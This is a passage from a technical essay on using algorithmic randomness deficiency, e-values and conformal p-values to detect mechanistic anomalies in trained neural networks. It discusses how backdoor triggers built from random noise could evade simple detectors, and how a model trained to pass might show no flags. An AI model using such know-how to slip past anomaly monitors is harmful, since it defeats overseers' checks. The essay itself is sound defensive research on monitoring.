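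The argument does not carry over directly to δ. For records stored as bits, P assigns probabilities to whole records, and a reversible recoding f gives each new record the same probability as the old one, so the first term of δ is unchanged. The second term can change by at most about K(f) bits, because a program can produce the new record by producing the old one and applying f, or recover the old record by inverting f. Switching between binary and decimal notation or reversing a record takes only a short program, so it changes δ only by a small constant.

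This also limits the swap. A recoding that puts a normal record with a δ of 2 in the place of an outlier with a δ of 60 must itself take at least about 58 bits to describe. Gács proves more generally that applying any computable function f, reversible or not, can raise the deficiency of data only by about the complexity of f, apart from a term for P that a more refined definition removes. Discarding part of a record can hide an anomaly, but it cannot create one if the rule for what to discard is simple.

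The guarantee is weaker for complicated recodings. In a layer of 1,000 units, each on or off with equal probability, a run that switches on exactly the first 500 has a δ of nearly 1,000 bits. If we renumber the units in a fixed but random order, the same run produces an irregular string with a δ near 0. This does not contradict the theorem, because a random renumbering takes about 8,500 bits to describe. But the numbering of units within a layer is usually arbitrary, and renumbering them, with the connections adjusted to match, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Someone who applies δ to activations must therefore decide which orderings and groupings are meaningful.

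Le Lan and Dinh accept that ratios of two densities survive recoding, but point out that a ratio requires an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed. δ includes such a guess: 2^δ(x) equals 2^(−K(x | P*)) divided by P(x), which compares P with a background distribution that gives more weight to whatever has a short description. They also note that the probabilities of whole records depend on how one divides the data into distinct cases. This applies to δ as well. If we recorded the Gaussian activation to 10 binary places instead of 30, the exact value 0 would have an improbability of only about 11 bits. So their argument rules out density scores but not δ, and they are right that no score works without prior assumptions. For δ, these enter through P, the rounding and the choice of universal machine.

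### What the additive constant means in practice

The limit on false alarms is the same for every prefix-free machine, though the choice of machine affects which anomalies δ catches. The proof that 2^δ averages at most 1 works for all such machines and has no unknown constant. An inspector who fixes the machine in advance can therefore use the limit of 2⁻ᵐ without correction. One who tries 1,024 machines and reports the highest score has to subtract 10 bits from it to keep the same limit.

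Whether δ catches a given anomaly can depend entirely on the machine. In Levin's example, fifteen digits that match π save about 50 bits, but the description must include a program for computing π. In an ordinary programming language, 50 bits is about six characters, which is too short for such a program unless the language has π built in. One machine might therefore give the elections a δ of 30 and another a δ near 0. With three hundred elections, the matches would save about 500 bits, so even a fifty-character program (400 bits) would leave a δ of nearly 100. Because of the constant, two machines can also rank two records in opposite orders if the records' scores differ by only a few bits.

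How much the choice of machine matters for a trained model therefore depends on how widely the anomaly shows up in the record. If tampering creates a simple pattern across thousands of activations, δ may run to thousands of bits and the choice of machine hardly matters. If the only sign is a special value in one activation, recorded to 16 bits and ordinary in size, a shorter description can save only about 16 bits, and a different machine could reverse the result.

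## Testing many mechanisms at once: false alarms against missed anomalies

A threshold of 20 bits flags at most about one normal record in a million, so reaching it is strong evidence of an anomaly when only one record is checked. But inspecting a large model involves many records. Suppose a model has a thousand components, such as layers or groups of units, and an inspector computes a randomness deficiency for each component on each of a million inputs, giving 10⁹ scores. Even if every component works normally on every input, a 20-bit threshold could raise up to 10⁹/2²⁰ ≈ 954 false alarms on average. With a 30-bit threshold, the average is at most about 0.93.

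Now suppose that the run also contains ten real anomalies, each worth 25 bits.

| Threshold | Average number of false flags, at most | Real anomalies caught | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 954 | 10 | 1% |
| 23 bits | 119 | 10 | 8% |
| 25 bits | 30 | 10 | 25% |
| 30 bits | 0.9 | 0 | 0% |

The last column assumes that the false flags reach their limit. At a threshold of 20 bits, the inspector then has 964 flags to check, which takes four working weeks at ten minutes each. At 30 bits there is almost nothing to check, but the detector misses all ten anomalies. A threshold of 25 bits would be best here, but nobody knows in advance how strong the anomalies will be.

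At a threshold of t bits, N normal records raise at most N · 2⁻ᵗ flags on average. A threshold of m + log₂ N keeps this average at or below 2⁻ᵐ, so testing N records adds about log₂ N bits to the threshold. For 10⁹ records this adds about 30 bits, and keeping the chance of any false flag below 1% takes almost 7 more. The calculation only adds up averages, so it holds even if the scores are strongly dependent, as they usually are for components that process the same input.

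Testing more features raises the threshold for flagging a record. With 1,000 separate statistics for each record, the Bonferroni correction raises it to 40 bits. Randomness deficiency, like the universal test, already includes a penalty for each pattern, so its threshold needs correcting only for the number of records.

The right value of N is not always clear. Shen imagines a laboratory where a thousand researchers all use a threshold of 0.05, so the laboratory publishes dozens of false findings. Yet a researcher who ran one test could reasonably object to being penalized for colleagues' tests, and Shen knows of no fully convincing reply. For a detector, the natural choice for N is the number of records covered by the operator's promise about false alarms. If the operator promises less than one false alarm a year and the model handles a million inputs a day, N is about 3.7 × 10¹¹ and the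 penalty is 38 bits.

The total number of flags is also evidence. Shen quotes Donald Knuth on a case in which none of twenty test results was suspicious individually, but their overall distribution was clearly wrong. If the scores in the example were independent, the number of false flags at 20 bits would typically vary by about 31 from run to run, so ten extra flags would go unnoticed. An excess of three hundred would show that something was wrong, but not which flags were real.

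### Limiting the share of false flags

An inspector who has time to check some false flags may prefer to limit the share of flags that are false. The *false discovery rate* is the average of this share, counting a run without flags as zero. In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed what is now the standard way to control it. For a permitted rate α, their procedure sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/N, and flags the records with the k smallest p-values.

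With α = 0.1 and 10⁹ scores, a lone anomaly needs a p-value of 10⁻¹⁰, or 33 bits, to be flagged, the same as under a 10% limit on the chance of any false flag. Ten anomalies need only 30 bits each, and a thousand need only about 23. The procedure would therefore still miss the ten 25-bit anomalies, but if there were a thousand of that strength, it would flag them all, along with about 110 normal records.

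If a run contains no real anomalies, every flag is false, so the false discovery rate is the probability of raising any flag. With that rate limited to 10%, the procedure raises no flags in such runs at least 90% of the time. The limit applies only to the average over many runs, and a single run may well have a much higher share of false flags.

Benjamini and Hochberg's guarantee requires p-values that are independent or positively dependent in a particular sense (Deng and Fu, 2026, *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*). A model's components may not satisfy this condition, since one component's score may tend to fall when another's rises. Wang and Ramdas remove the condition in *False discovery rate control with e-values* (2020) by using e-values, the values of e-tests. Their method, e-BH, applies Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure with 1/e in place of each p-value, and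 it controls the false discovery rate under any dependence among the e-values.

*A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) sketches the proof. If the procedure flags k records, each normal record among them adds 1/k to the share of false flags. The procedure flags a record only if its e-value is at least N/(αk), so 1/k is at most α/N times that e-value. An e-value averages at most 1 on normal records, so each normal record adds at most α/N on average, and all of them together add at most α. The proof holds for any dependence between the scores. It applies directly to 2^δ, while an inspector who starts from p-values must first convert them to e-values, which loses some bits.

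### Pooling weak evidence

E-values also let an inspector combine evidence from many records into one verdict on the whole run. The average of all 10⁹ e-values is itself an e-value, and it is at least as large as the highest one divided by 10⁹. A single score of 40 bits therefore leaves 10 bits of evidence that the run contains an anomaly, after subtracting the same log₂ N. Averaging does not help with the ten anomalies of 25 bits, which guarantee only that the average is at least 0.34.

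Independent e-values can also be multiplied, as *Optimal testing using combined test statistics across independent studies* (2023) notes, and this is much more powerful. Two independent scores of 25 bits combine to give 50 bits. The inspector cannot validly pick out the high e-values afterwards and multiply only those, but can average the products over every possible selection.

Suppose that all ten anomalies occur on the same input and that the thousand components are independent under P. There are about 2⁷⁸ ways to choose ten components out of a thousand and about 2²⁰ inputs, so there are about 2⁹⁸ products of ten scores. The product for the ten anomalies is 2²⁵⁰, so the average is at least 2¹⁵², which gives at least 152 bits of evidence against the run. If the ten anomalies could be anywhere among the 10⁹ records, there would be about 2²⁷⁷ products, and a single product of 2²⁵⁰ would not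 guarantee any evidence against the run. An unusual mechanism that leaves weak traces in many components at once is therefore far easier to detect than the same number of scattered traces. The components of a real model are not independent, but the calculation still works if each score tests a component given the values of the components before it.

Multiplying e-values also suits a model in use, whose inputs arrive one after another. An inspector can keep a running product of the e-values, provided that each averages at most 1 given everything seen so far. The probability that the product ever reaches 1,000 is then at most 1/1000, so the inspector can check it after every input and stop at any time. *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* lists this optional stopping among the advantages of e-tests. Ordinary p-values do not allow it. Someone who tosses a fair coin and recalculates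 the p-value after each toss will eventually see it fall below 0.05.

A running product is better at finding lasting changes than single anomalies. If each normal input lowers the logarithm of the product by a tenth of a bit, 250 normal inputs cancel a 25-bit anomaly. To catch single anomalies in an endless stream, the inspector can add log₂(t(t + 1)) bits to the threshold for input number t, which keeps the sum of the false alarm probabilities finite. This adds 40 bits for the millionth input, compared with 20 if the inspector knew in advance that the run would have a million inputs.

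### How much evidence clean examples can give

These calculations assume that the inspector knows P, but in practice there is only a sample of trusted cases. A *conformal p-value* needs nothing more. The inspector chooses any anomaly score, computes it for n clean examples that played no part in designing it, and then computes it for the new case:

p = (1 + number of clean examples that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

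If 4 out of 999 clean examples score at least as high as the new case, p is 5/1000. This p-value is valid whatever the shape of P because, if the new case is also normal, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000 cases.

A case that scores higher than all n clean examples has a p-value of 1/(n + 1), the lowest possible. A million clean examples therefore limit the evidence to about 20 bits, however strange the new case is.

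Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) show in *Beyond Validity* that Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure can therefore flag k of N test cases only if 1/(n + 1) is at most αk/N, where n is the number of clean examples. With a thousand clean examples, a thousand test cases and α = 0.1, it flags either no cases or at least ten. Even a perfect score then catches only 3% of the anomalies on average if the batch contains five, though it catches all of them if there are ten. With a million clean inputs, 10⁹ scores and the same α, the minimum rises to 10,000, so ten anomalies would almost certainly go unflagged even if each were worth 1,000 bits under the true P.

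Pooling the clean scores from all thousand components would give a billion scores, but this is not safe in general because the components may tend to score high on the same inputs. In that case, a million inputs still provide only about a million separate cases.

Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, give N/(αk) as a rule of thumb for how many clean examples are enough, where k is the number of anomalies that an inspector who knew P could expect to find. For 10⁹ scores, ten such anomalies and α = 0.1, that is a billion clean examples. They also prove that with far fewer clean examples than tests, no procedure can in general control the false discovery rate and still find nearly as much as an inspector who knows P. Far fewer clean examples are enough when anomalies are common. If half of the cases are anomalous, five or ten may do. Their own application, a search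 for faint galaxies, had about 3.3 million tests and as many clean values, which astronomers obtained by reversing the sign of the dips in the same data.

Subtracting a random fraction of a step from each p-value can bring it below the floor. Deng and Fu prove that one way of doing this preserves control of the false discovery rate under suitable assumptions, but conclude that it does not generally replace a larger clean sample. In the example, a score above all million clean ones would get a p-value below 2⁻³⁰ about once in a thousand times, no matter how far it exceeded them.

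The p-values also depend on each other because they share one clean sample. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that this invalidates Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers. With three times as many test cases as clean examples, a nominal false alarm rate of 5% becomes 20.5% in large samples. Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure still works because the dependence is positive, but its guarantee holds only on average over possible clean samples, and an inspector has just one, which may be unrepresentative. For a detector that flags any case that scores higher than every clean example, about one clean sample in twenty gives a false alarm rate at least three times the nominal one.

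A detector that fits a formula to the same million examples can report 60 bits, but about 40 of those bits depend on the assumed shape of P, such as a Gaussian tail, in a region where the examples cannot confirm it.

### Why some outliers are unavoidable

With ideal scores and large enough samples, even a model working normally will raise some flags. Epstein (2013) proves in *All Sampling Methods Produce Outliers* that no computable random procedure can produce arbitrarily large samples without outliers. Large samples drawn from P can be expected to include one-in-a-million events, but the theorem also covers procedures that do not draw from P and are designed to avoid outliers.

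Epstein (2022), in *The Outlier Theorem Revisited*, gives a sharper version, with these conditions:

- P is computable. It may also vary with the sample size, if one program computes all the versions.
- The sampler is a program with access to random bits. Given a number N, it halts with probability 1 and returns N different strings.
- The score of a string is its level, in bits, on a universal p-test.

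Then there is a constant c, depending on P and the sampler, such that for every n and k, the highest score among 2ⁿ strings exceeds n − k − c with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−2^k). With 2³⁰ strings and k = 3, the highest score exceeds 27 − c with probability over 99.9%.

The proof starts with a random set S that includes each string with probability M/N, so S has expected probability M/N under P. A sample of N different strings misses S with probability below e^(−M). Some particular set must therefore have probability at most 2M/N under P and still contain at least one string from the sampler with probability above 1 − 2e^(−M). Since P and the sampler are computable, a program can search until it finds such a set. This set is improbable under P and has a short description, so all its members are outliers. If N is 2ⁿ and M is 2ᵏ, they score about n − k bits.

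The strings must be different because a sampler could otherwise repeat one typical string forever. The sampler must also halt. Epstein describes one that may not. It guesses how many strings of a given length are atypical, searches until it has found that many, and returns some of the others. If the guess is too high, the search never ends. If the guess is exactly right, which happens with probability at least 2⁻ⁿ, the sample contains no outliers. A weaker limit applies to samplers of this kind. Their probability of halting with no score above n − k is at most on the order of k · 2⁻ᵏ.

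Many of a deployed model's inputs come from people and cameras rather than a program. Epstein extends the theorem to samplers that are not computable, as long as they have only finite information about the halting sequence, an infinite list of which programs eventually stop. *On the Existence of Anomalies* (Epstein, 2023) applies it to physical sources such as weather forecasts, under the postulate that mathematical sequences like the halting sequence are independent of physical ones.

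An inspector with the ideal score should therefore expect some flags from normal operation at any threshold well below log₂ N, and should choose a threshold by the number of flags that people can check. It is hard to say how far below log₂ N the threshold must be, because c can be as large as the length of a program for the sampler. For a large model whose weights P does not already describe, that program could be far longer than 30 bits, and the theorem would then guarantee nothing about 10⁹ records. The theorem also does not apply to scores that a program can compute, since a sampler could compute such a score for each record and discard the high ones. If a working detector raises no flags, the records may be normal, or someone may have selected the records or trained the model to pass.

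## Tracing an anomaly to one mechanism

A high score for a whole run shows that something unusual happened, but not where it started. One unusual value early in a computation can disturb everything that depends on it, so an inspector may find a hundred unusual activations with a single cause. In *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation*, Ebtekar, Wang and Janzing prove that, under certain conditions, the randomness deficiency of a whole record is the sum of scores for each mechanism that helped produce it. Under this decomposition, a mechanism with a high score is a root cause.

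### Splitting the score

The theorem applies to a *causal graph*, a loop-free diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In the vault example, one arrow runs from the diamond to the camera's picture and another from the picture to the file on the owner's disk. A node's *parents* are its direct causes. A *causal mechanism* is the probability distribution of one variable given its parents, such as the probability of each picture given what is in the vault.

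Each variable xⱼ with parents paⱼ and causal mechanism Pⱼ has a conditional deficiency:

δ(xⱼ | paⱼ) = −log₂ Pⱼ(xⱼ | paⱼ) − K(xⱼ | (paⱼ, Pⱼ)*)

The asterisk again stands for a shortest program. The score is high if xⱼ does not fit its causes. Suppose a robber takes the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the lens. The picture does not fit an empty vault, so the camera gets a high score. The file is a faithful copy of the picture, so its score stays near 0, even though the file misleads the owner.

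The theorem states that, up to an additive constant,

δ(x₁, …, xₙ) = δ(x₁ | pa₁) + … + δ(xₙ | paₙ)

For one cause x and one effect y, the improbabilities add up because P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x). Description lengths also add up, since the shortest description of the pair is as long as the shortest description of x plus the shortest description of y for a reader who has that description of x. But the joint score assumes a reader who has both causal mechanisms, while each separate score assumes a reader who has only one. The joint score therefore equals the sum of the separate scores only if knowing how y depends on x doesn't help to describe x, and knowing how x is distributed doesn't help to describe y once the reader has x.

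The *algorithmic Markov condition* guarantees both. Two strings are *algorithmically independent* if having one does not shorten the description of the other by more than a constant. The condition treats each causal mechanism as a string and adds it to the graph as a further cause of its variable. The mechanisms must be independent of each other, and each variable must be independent of everything it does not influence, given its parents and its mechanism. The abstract published in 2025 states the assumption more loosely, as a principle of independent mechanisms, and a revised version names the algorithmic Markov condition, but the theorem is the same in both.

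The proof for larger graphs adds one variable at a time, and each step can add a constant error. If each step were off by 20 bits, the sum for a graph of a thousand variables could be off by 20,000 bits. The theorem is therefore more informative when a system is divided into a few large parts than into many small ones.

### Weak outliers and strong ones

If only one causal mechanism has a high score, the deficiency of the whole record equals that score. Leaving variables out of a record can raise its deficiency by at most a constant, so no single variable can be more anomalous than the root cause. Ebtekar, Wang and Janzing summarise this as "weak outliers cannot cause strong ones". An inspector who finds a 60-bit anomaly in one variable can rule out a 20-bit anomaly as its only cause.

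This works only if the inspector scores the cause given its own parents. In one of the paper's examples, X₁ is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, X₂ is 2X₁ plus noise, and X₃ is X₁ − X₂ plus noise. Both noise terms also have standard deviation 1. If X₁ is 0 and someone sets X₂ to 10, X₃ will be about −10.

| Variable | Variance on normal data | Main term of the score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
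| X₂ on its own | 5 | 14 |
| X₃ on its own | 3 | 24 |
| X₂ given X₁ | 1 | 72 |

(The paper prints the first two variances as 3 and 2, but the order of the scores is the same.) When each variable is judged on its own, the effect X₃ looks more anomalous than its cause X₂. A value of 10 for X₂ would be fairly ordinary if X₁ were 4 or 5, but it is very odd when X₁ is 0. The score of 72 bits reflects this departure from the usual relationship between X₁ and X₂.

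The result extends Levin's principle of randomness conservation. *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (Levin 2026, first published in 1984) defines the *mutual information* of two objects as I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y), the number of bits saved by describing x and y together. Processing x with a fixed algorithm cannot increase its information about y by more than a constant. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains that a similar law holds exactly for random variables, but the version for individual strings needs a subtler proof and holds only within a small tolerance.

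The principle, applied to deficiency, implies that a simple recoding cannot create a large anomaly. A noisy mechanism can create one by chance, but only rarely. Gács shows that the probability of raising the deficiency by m + c bits, where c is a constant, is below 2⁻ᵐ. A simple noisy mechanism therefore adds 10 + c bits less than once in 1,024 runs. The constant depends on the length of the mechanism's description, which makes the principle nearly useless for a large trained model, whose weights may take billions of bits to describe. Ebtekar, Wang and Janzing require mechanisms to be independent instead of simple, so the length of the weights' description would not matter if a trained model met that requirement.

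### A random string inside a mechanism

The paper includes an example in which independence fails and the theorem fails with it. The input x is a string of d fair coin tosses. The mechanism contains a fixed string x₀ of the same length, which is itself incompressible, and outputs the XOR of x and x₀. XOR compares two strings position by position and writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. With d = 8 and x₀ = `10110010`, two inputs give these outputs:

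`01100111` → `11010101`

`10110010` → `00000000`

The second input is x₀ itself, so it matches the stored string at every bit. Eight bits are too few for a meaningful score, so we set d to 1,000 and again use x₀ as the input. The figures below are approximate.

| Object | Improbability (bits) | Shortest description (bits) | Deficiency (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, for a reader without the mechanism | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
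| Output, for a reader with the input and the mechanism | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input and output, for a reader with the mechanism | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Output on its own | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The input looks like any other thousand coin tosses, and the mechanism is deterministic and behaved as it always does, so their separate scores add up to 0. The joint score is 1,000, the highest possible for a thousand-bit record, because a reader who has the mechanism can describe the pair as "the stored string, followed by zeros".

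The example does not contradict Levin's principle, because this mechanism takes about 1,000 bits to describe, but it does violate the algorithmic Markov condition, because the input and the mechanism share 1,000 bits of information. The anomaly is the match between the two, so neither is a root cause by itself. Such a match would almost never happen by chance, which suggests that someone copied one from the other.

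### What this means for a network

No published work seems to apply the decomposition to the layers of a neural network, so the steps that follow are deductions from the definitions. The graph is a chain from the input through each layer to the output, and each layer's causal mechanism is its fixed rule, including its weights.

Given the previous layer's activations, a layer has only one possible result. That result has probability 1, so its improbability is 0 bits, and a short program can compute it by applying the layer's rule. The conditional deficiency of every layer is therefore about 0 on every input, including inputs that contain a backdoor trigger. A layer could get a high score only if the hardware failed or someone altered the activations during the run. In a mechanistic anomaly, such as the robber tampering with the vault in Christiano's example, every layer of the model still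 follows its usual rule, and only the input has changed.

This leaves the input as the only possible source of deficiency. Let w be the weights, and define the deficiency of an input given the weights as

δ(x | w) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x | P*, w)

Adding all the activations to the record leaves its improbability unchanged, because they have probability 1 given the input. It changes the description length by at most a constant, because a short program can compute the activations from x and w. The deficiency of the input and activations together is therefore δ(x | w), up to a constant, even if the algorithmic Markov condition fails. Randomness conservation implies that a record of the activations alone cannot have a higher deficiency. An ideal test on activations therefore detects no anomaly that an ideal test on inputs would miss, provided that the second test also has the weights.

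The activations can also reveal less than the input. *Layerwise computability and image randomness* (2016) proves, for infinite sequences, that the deficiency of a map's output equals the lowest deficiency among the inputs that produce it, up to a constant that depends on the map. ("Layerwise" refers to the levels of a Martin-Löf test, not to the layers of a neural network.) If finite records behave similarly, the output "airplane" is only as anomalous as the most ordinary photograph that produces it. The same applies to the predicted picture of the diamond, which an untouched vault would also have produced. An inspector has to look at an earlier stage, before the network discards what distinguishes the anomalous input from an ordinary one.

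Looking inside the model can still make the evidence much easier to find. In the XOR example, an inspector who sees only the input has to notice that an irregular string of 1,000 bits matches a string somewhere in the mechanism. In the output, that match appears as a row of zeros. Martin-Löf's test on the number of ones places that row at level 999 but does not flag x₀ as unusual. The mechanism has already made a comparison that the inspector might never have thought to make. A unit that responds only to a backdoor's trigger would help in the same way, since a simple check on that unit could replace a search through all possible patterns in the input.

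But a later layer can hide the evidence again. If the next layer applied XOR with a second stored string, the zeros would become a string that looks like coin tosses. The theory therefore gives no general rule for which layer to inspect.

### Triggers and memorised examples

The weights can raise an input's score only by making it easier to describe:

δ(x | w) − δ(x) = K(x | P*) − K(x | P*, w)

The right-hand side is the information the weights hold about this particular input beyond what P already captures. It excludes general knowledge about the data, because P* provides that.

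This difference matters for backdoors. A checkerboard in the corner of an image has a short description even without the weights, so an ideal test flags it as long as P makes checkerboards rare. An attacker could instead use a trigger of 1,000 random bits, spread over the image so that it looks like camera noise. If P makes all such noise patterns equally likely, the image is ordinary under P. But the attacker has trained the network to recognise the pattern, so the network may contain a unit that responds most strongly to it. A program can then describe the pattern by giving the unit's number and searching for the noise that activates the unit most. With a million units, the number takes about 20 bits, so the trigger has a deficiency of about 980 bits minus the length of the search program. Describing a 15-bit trigger this way would save nothing, because the unit's number is longer than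 the trigger.

The same score also flags harmless inputs. Suppose a language model has memorised a table of 300 random digits that appears on many web pages. The digits amount to about 1,000 bits and look ordinary under a P that treats all digits as equally likely. Given the weights, a program needs to store only the first dozen digits, about 40 bits, and can have the model complete the rest. The table then scores about 960 bits minus the length of the program, almost as much as the trigger. δ(x | w) measures how much information the input and the weights share, whether it comes from an attack or from text repeated across the web.

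The flag may still be correct in one respect. If the model uses one mechanism to handle unfamiliar digits and another to recall this table, and the trusted data contain no memorised text, then the table triggers a mechanism that the trusted data do not. That would make it a mechanistic anomaly, but no cause for concern.

The limit on false alarms also still holds, because for any fixed weights, 2^δ(x | w) averages at most 1 over fresh draws from P. A model that has memorised a million tables has memorised a tiny share of the 10³⁰⁰ possible ones, so a fresh random table will almost never be among them. But the training examples are not fresh draws, because training used them to set the weights. An inspector who measures the false alarm rate on training data could find every memorised example flagged, a rate far above the limit. The trusted data should therefore include cases the model did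 not see in training.

A model's size limits how many examples it can memorise. Suppose a network has a billion weights of 16 bits each, or 16 billion bits in total. If its training examples are independent, the information the weights hold about each example adds up to at most about 16 billion bits. With a billion training examples, the average is at most about 16 bits, which is below a threshold of 20. But the same weights could hold 1,000 bits about each of 16 million examples and almost nothing about the rest. Most of the training data would then pass the test, and the memorised 1.6% would get very high scores.

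### Training and the independence assumption

In physics, it is usually reasonable to assume that a mechanism is independent of its input. Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf, in *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law*, postulate that the starting state of a physical system typically shares no algorithmic information with the law that governs it. For example, the laws of motion contain no information about where the planets started.

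Training breaks this assumption because it computes the weights from examples of the inputs. An attacker can also create a dependence in the opposite direction by computing an input from the weights, for example by searching for the image that most strongly activates a chosen unit.

The layers of a network also depend on each other, because training adjusts them together and fits each layer to the output of the previous one. Even the arbitrary order of a layer's units creates shared information, since the weights into the layer and the weights out of it both reflect that order. For a layer of 1,000 units, this shared order could shorten a description of the second set of weights, given the first, by up to about 8,500 bits.

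In an exact, deterministic network, this dependence between layers doesn't affect the layers' scores, which are about 0 anyway. It matters when an inspector tries to get useful scores from individual layers.

### Adding noise to get a score for each layer

An inspector can replace the exact rule of each layer with an approximate one. For example, the inspector could predict a unit's activation from 50 of the 1,000 units in the previous layer and treat the errors as Gaussian noise. Suppose that the errors on trusted data have a standard deviation of 0.1. If a new input gives an activation that is 1.0 away from the prediction, the error is ten standard deviations, and the unit's conditional deficiency is at least about 65 bits, up to a constant. The layers now have scores that differ from 0, and the inspector can compare them to find where the anomaly started. (Most of those 65 bits again depend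 on the assumed Gaussian shape.)

The network contains no randomness, though, and the noise is just the error from everything the approximation leaves out. Adding more units as predictors reduces this error. With all 1,000 units and the exact rule, the errors disappear and every layer scores 0 again, so a more accurate model of the network can be a worse anomaly detector.

The XOR problem can also reappear between layers. Suppose the errors in layer 3 form an irregular pattern that a unit in layer 4 has learned to recognise. The pattern looks like noise given only the approximate model of layer 3, so its deficiency is near 0, but it may have a short description given the model of layer 4 as well. The joint deficiency can then be much higher than the sum of the layers' scores, and no single layer accounts for the difference. Such cases may be common, since training teaches each layer to recognise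 patterns from the one before.

The failure affects missed anomalies more than false alarms. Knowing more about the other layers can only shorten a layer's description, so the sum of the layers' scores never exceeds the joint deficiency by more than a constant for each layer. If the approximate model is correct on normal data, the sum is also valid evidence on its own, because each layer's score tests that layer given the ones before it. An inspector can therefore trust a high total as much as they trust the approximate model, but cannot conclude from a low total that the input is ordinary, or from a single high score that the anomaly lies entirely in that layer.

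The choice of approximation can also decide whether a case counts as an anomaly. In Filan's example of a model that checks the date, the check always gives the same result on trusted data, so an approximate model can fit those data without it. If the approximate model omits the check, the activations that depend on it will be far from their predicted values on day 50, and their layer will get a high score. If the inspector includes the check and the exact rule that follows from it, the prediction will be correct on day 50 and the score will be about 0.

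## Choosing what counts as normal

The same object can be very anomalous under one null distribution P and ordinary under another. For example, suppose a 1,000-bit string has a 0 in every odd position and coin tosses in the even ones. Under a fair coin, its improbability is 1,000 bits, but it can be described in about 500 bits, so δ is about 500. If P instead gives equal probability to every string with zeros in the odd positions, the improbability falls to 500 bits, which is about the description length, so δ is about 0.

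*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives this kind of string as an example and adds that the string is also typical of the set containing only itself. We can make any object look normal by choosing P after seeing the object, just as we can make it look anomalous by choosing the test afterwards.

### Three baselines for a trained model

P could describe the trusted inputs. This may flag too many inputs, since Xu's adding model would trigger a flag the first time it received larger numbers than before.

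P could instead describe the activations on trusted inputs, at one layer or in a summary such as which units are active. If larger numbers activate the same units as smaller ones, the summary looks normal and the test doesn't flag them. This choice of P is closer to the definition of a mechanistic anomaly, but the inspector has to pick the summary.

With either baseline, the trusted data do not determine P, because P has to extend them to unseen cases and there are many ways to do that. If P gave equal probability to each of a million trusted records and none to anything else, every new record would have an infinite deficiency. If P spread its probability evenly over all possible records, the trusted records would look anomalous, because they share patterns that P leaves out.

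The last option is to test the weights themselves, with P as the distribution from which the developers drew the initial weights. Under this P, everything the model has learned is anomalous. Suppose an image classifier correctly assigns one of ten labels to each of its 60,000 training images. If a network with random weights guessed each label independently, it would do this with probability 10⁻⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰, an improbability of about 199,000 bits. A backdoor would add to the anomaly, but so does the ability to recognise wings, so this baseline cannot separate good mechanisms from bad ones. It does measure how much there is to explain.

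Whether a random network's outputs for different inputs are independent depends on its activation function, the fixed curve that each unit applies to its total input. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) study this dependence in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. With ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, the outputs for different inputs become more alike as layers are added. With tanh, or with ReLU shifted down by about 0.4 so that it averages zero on Gaussian inputs, the correlation between outputs shrinks exponentially with depth, provided that the network is wide enough. A network that gives nearly the same answer to every input is therefore normal among deep random ReLU networks but very unlikely among deep random tanh networks.

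### When P is only partly known

An inspector may know the general form of P but not its details. Bienvenu and colleagues handle this case by testing against a whole class of distributions. Their main example is a coin of unknown bias, where an e-test for the class must average at most 1 under every possible bias. They prove that a sequence's score on the universal test for the class equals, up to a constant factor, the lowest of its scores on the universal tests for each bias. A sequence therefore fails only if it is atypical under every bias.

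For a string x of n tosses with k ones, the main term of this deficiency is

log₂ C(n, k) − K(x | n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of strings of length n with k ones. The formula ignores how many ones there are and measures only whether their arrangement has a pattern. For 1,000 tosses, the approximate scores are as follows.

| String | Deficiency under a fair coin (bits) | Deficiency under an unknown bias (bits) |
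|---|---|---|
| 200 ones in irregular places | 275 | 0 |
| 200 ones followed by 800 zeros | 990 | 717 |
| Zeros and ones alternating | 1,000 | 995 |

The same formula applies to a network unit that is either on or off. Suppose the unit was off for 999,999 trusted inputs and is on for the new one. There are a million strings of this length with a single 1, and "the 1 comes last" is a short description of this one, so the deficiency is about 20 bits minus a constant. The inspector does not need to know how often the unit is normally on. A conformal p-value based on about a million clean examples has the same 20-bit limit.

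Bienvenu and colleagues extend the theorem from coins to any class that is effectively compact, which roughly means that a program can confirm when a finite list of approximate descriptions covers the whole class. But adding distributions to a class can only lower the scores. If the class contained every distribution, then for any object it would include one that always produces that object, so no object would fail. With a class test, the inspector has fewer details to get right but still has to choose the class.

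### An explanation in place of a distribution

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) instead proposes starting with an explanation of the model's behaviour. It calls these explanations heuristic because their estimates start from a default assumption of no structure and change whenever someone points some out. ARC's Jacob Hilton describes how to score them in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. The total surprise is the surprise of the explanation itself, meaning the number of bits by which things "just worked out" in it, plus the surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

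Hilton's example is a circuit with eight TRUE/FALSE inputs. It has two halves, each of which combines the same eight inputs through seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the wires. A final OR gate joins the halves. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

| What the explanation covers | Surprise of the explanation (bits) | Surprise that remains (bits) | Total (bits) |
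|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

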